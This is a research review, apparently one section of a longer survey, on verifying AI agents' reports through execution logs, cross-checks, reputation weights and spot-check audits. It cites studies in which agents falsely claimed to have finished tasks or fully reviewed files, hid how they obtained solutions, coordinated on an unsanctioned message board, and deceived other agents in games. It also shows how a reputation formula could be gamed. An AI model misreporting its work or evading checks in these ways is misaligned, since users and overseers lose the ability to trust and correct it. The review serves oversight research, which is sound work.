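A system can often check what agents did instead of relying on their reports. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) compares the two approaches. When the system accepted agents' reports that a task was complete, 21 of 56 completions were false. When it checked the actual state at the time of the report, 1 of 56 was false. A completion also counts as false if later observations contradict it, so a check at report time can miss a result that doesn't last.

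The drawback is that someone must define "complete" in a form that software can test. Records of individual actions aren't enough to show that a job is complete. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". All of those actions would appear in a log, but the pull request it was supposed to update tracked a different branch, so the job wasn't done. Claims that overstated success made up 69% of the unfaithful claims in that study.

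A log can also omit which information an agent acted on. For example, it might show that an agent received a corrected price and later placed an order, but not which price the agent used, so a reader can't tell whether the agent did its duty. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) therefore allows a verdict of "undetermined" when the surviving records fit both a compliant run and a violation.

A log should record agents' choices as well as the actions executed. In Liu and colleagues' Stag Hunt, software changed the corrupted agents' choices, so a log of executed actions alone would wrongly attribute those changes to the agents.

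Agents must also be unable to edit the log, because a log they can edit is just another report from them. Casey and colleagues cite a 2026 investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into roughly 1,200 agents that coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. Some of the agents tested ways to hide how they had obtained their solutions.

### Cross-checks and copies of one model

When no log exists, a second source can help if it learns the facts independently. Asking more agents to read the same testimony is a poor substitute. Yan and colleagues showed the record of the deceptive discussions to three observers who had seen none of the moves. The observers reached fewer wrong majorities than the participants (18 against 51), but about as many correct ones (32 against 31). When the observers joined the discussion, wrong majorities fell by 90%, but correct ones fell too. Adding observers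 is therefore useful if a wrong decision is worse than no decision.

Becker and colleagues tested a verifier agent that listed unsupported claims before the vote. It changed 2% to 25% of final answers but never raised accuracy. It ran after the other agents had stated their solutions, which may have been too late to help.

Repetition can make a single source look like several. In Yan and colleagues' discussions, honest agents cited the liar's testimony, and others then cited those agents. By the last round, agents that relied only on the false testimony were on average 2.7 steps from the original, compared with 1.3 for agents that relied only on the true testimony. Counting the agents who repeat a claim therefore overstates the evidence for it. Yan and colleagues recommend marking statements as first-hand or relayed.

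Copies of one model are not independent witnesses, even if they answer separately. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers and each witness is right 80% of the time, so the odds that a single witness is right are 4 to 1. Now suppose that half the time, a shared cause, such as a gap in their training, makes all the copies give the same answer, and the rest of the time they err independently. The table shows the odds that a unanimous answer is right.

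| Witnesses who all agree | Independent | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 6.0 to 1 |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 6.3 to 1 |
| 10 | over 1,000,000 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 |

Matching reports from three copies of an agent are only slightly stronger evidence than a report from one. Matching reports from ten copies are weaker evidence than from three, because that much agreement suggests the answers had a shared cause.

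The 50% figure is invented, but Becker and colleagues' results suggest that copies of a model share many errors. A majority vote among three uninformed samples of the same model was at most 4 points more accurate than a single sample. By comparison, a majority vote among three independent judges who are each right 80% of the time would be right about 90% of the time. Some of the overlap may come from hard questions, which different models would also get wrong.

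Mixing models should help with errors that come from one model's training, but it protects less against a false source that all the models read. Becker and colleagues had each of their three models write misleading passages and tested all three models on them. The passages lowered accuracy for every combination of writing model and tested model, by 12 to 55 points.

The classical algorithms that *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* draws on have the same weakness. They guarantee agreement only if fewer than a third of the agents are malicious. That guarantee doesn't help if every agent reads the same corrupted file, because there may be no honest majority with the right information.

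### Weighting senders by their record

A system can also give more weight to senders whose past reports were accurate. Liu and colleagues give a formula for this, which they use to describe agents' choices and have not tested as a repair. Each sender has a count a of past reports that matched the outcome of the hunt and a count b of those that didn't. Its weight is

a/(a + b)

with a starting at 1 and b at 0. A new sender therefore has a weight of 1, which falls to 1/2 if its first report fails to match.

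Weighting senders by whether their reports match the outcome can penalize honest agents along with a deceiver. In El Mir and colleagues' game, for example, the deceiver and the honest players would all announce stag, the hunt would fail, and all of them would lose the same weight. To single out the deceiver, the system would have to compare each announcement with that sender's own action, which requires an execution log or some other check that doesn't come from the senders.

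The formula is also easy to exploit. After 19 matching reports, one false report lowers a sender's weight only from 1 to 0.95, so an agent could tell the truth about small matters and lie about a large one. An agent that could return under a new name would regain its full weight. A system could count recent and important reports more heavily and start new senders at a low weight, but honest newcomers would then have little influence at first.

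### How many reports to check

Checking everything would defeat the purpose of delegation, as *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) points out. Spot checks are cheaper and can still discourage lying. Suppose a lie gains its sender g points if nobody checks it and costs the sender F points if someone does. If the system checks a random share p of reports, the average value of a lie is

(1 − p)g − pF

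and this is zero or less if

p ≥ g/(g + F)

If a lie gains an agent 2 points (g = 2) and the penalty for being caught is 8 (F = 8), checking 20% of reports removes the expected gain from lying. Raising the penalty to 18 lowers the required share to 10%. With the penalty at 8, the required share rises to 40% if checks detect only half of the lies they examine. If checks detect every lie but the liar keeps its 2 points when caught, the required share is 25% (p ≥ g/F).

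The calculation assumes that senders know the audit rate, cannot predict which reports the system will check, and compare gains and penalties correctly. Assuming this of language-model agents is risky. When g = 0, the formula requires no checks, but Llama 3 70B sometimes lied in Taylor and Bergen's games even when every payoff was zero.

An agent that starts each task with an empty history has no record of being caught lying in an earlier one, so a penalty can affect its reports only if the operator describes the penalty in the prompt or applies it in training. No penalty will deter an agent from reporting by mistake that it has finished a job, because the agent isn't weighing what it could gain by lying.

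If a 20% audit doesn't deter agents from sending false reports, it catches only about 20% of them. Suppose 38 of 100 completion reports are false, about the rate in *When the Consumer Is an Agent* when the system relied on agents' word. Checking 20 reports at random would catch about 8 false ones and miss about 30. Spot checks are better at identifying repeat offenders. If every check of a false report detects it, an agent that sends ten false reports has an 89% chance of being caught at least once.

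For honest mistakes, the loss from acting on a false report is a better guide to what to check. A reliable check is worthwhile when πL > c, where π is the probability that the report is false, L is the loss from acting on it if it is false, and c is the cost of the check. A report that is 95% reliable is worth checking at a cost of 1 point if an error would lose 50. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* adds that checking helps little if the result can't change the decision.

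### From games to work

A deployed agent can often check a report by opening the relevant file, running a test or asking the person it works for, and it seldom has a table of payoffs. These differences might make it less vulnerable to false reports than a player in a game, though being able to check helps only if the agent does it.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of documents or code that were small enough to read in full. The agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen a single line unique to it,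 so the true gaps were probably larger.

These reports went to users, but an agent that supervises others may receive the same kind. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". In a separate experiment, they required the main agent to delegate parts of the review to subagents. This increased the share of files opened, but a large majority of the incomplete reviews were still misleading.

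Agents can also keep false information after the task in which it arose. *Right Answers, Wrong States* (2026) studies agents that retain unreliable information in healthcare and disaster-response tasks, and warns that using it in later decisions is risky.

Evidence from real use comes mostly from developers' sessions with individual coding agents. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 such sessions. Most episodes of misalignment wasted developers' effort and reduced their trust but did no other damage, and most of the visible fixes required the user to correct the agent explicitly. Smyth and colleagues report that inaccurate accounts of the agent's own work made up 23% of the episodes. In a chain of agents, the person who could make the correction may see only the final summary.

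There is therefore strong reason to expect that agents in deployed systems will also believe false reports, but much weaker reason to expect that they will defect in response. In a deployed system, defection might mean skipping one's share of the tests after reading that another agent had skipped its own. No published field study appears to have measured whether false reports cause this. An agent that shares the other agent's goal might even do extra work to make up for the tests it believes were skipped.

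Rates of dishonesty don't seem to transfer either. *Four Bridges* and Smyth and colleagues' file reviews tested several of the same models. In the next table, the first column of figures shows the percentage of games in which the informed agent was deceptive, including by keeping quiet about the death room. The other two columns show percentages of incomplete reviews.

| Model | Deceptive in the game | Misleading about the review | Explicitly claimed a full review |
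|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6 | 90 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59 | 83 | 64 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 75 | 74 |
| Grok 4.6 | 100 | 76 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 59 | 59 |

Terra was the most honest of the eight models in the game but gave misleading reports on nine in ten of its incomplete reviews. Opus 5 was deceptive in every game but had the lowest rate of misleading reviews. Across the two settings, the models were more consistent in how they deceived than in how often. Grok mostly misled by withholding what it knew. In 69% of games, it stayed silent or endorsed a plan that put another agent in the death room, and in 66% of incomplete reviews, it didn't disclose the gap. Opus 5 and Fable 5 mostly misled through what they wrote, by proposing the death room to another agent or claiming a full review. An execution log can expose a false claim of completion, but catching an omission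 also requires a list of what the agent was supposed to do.
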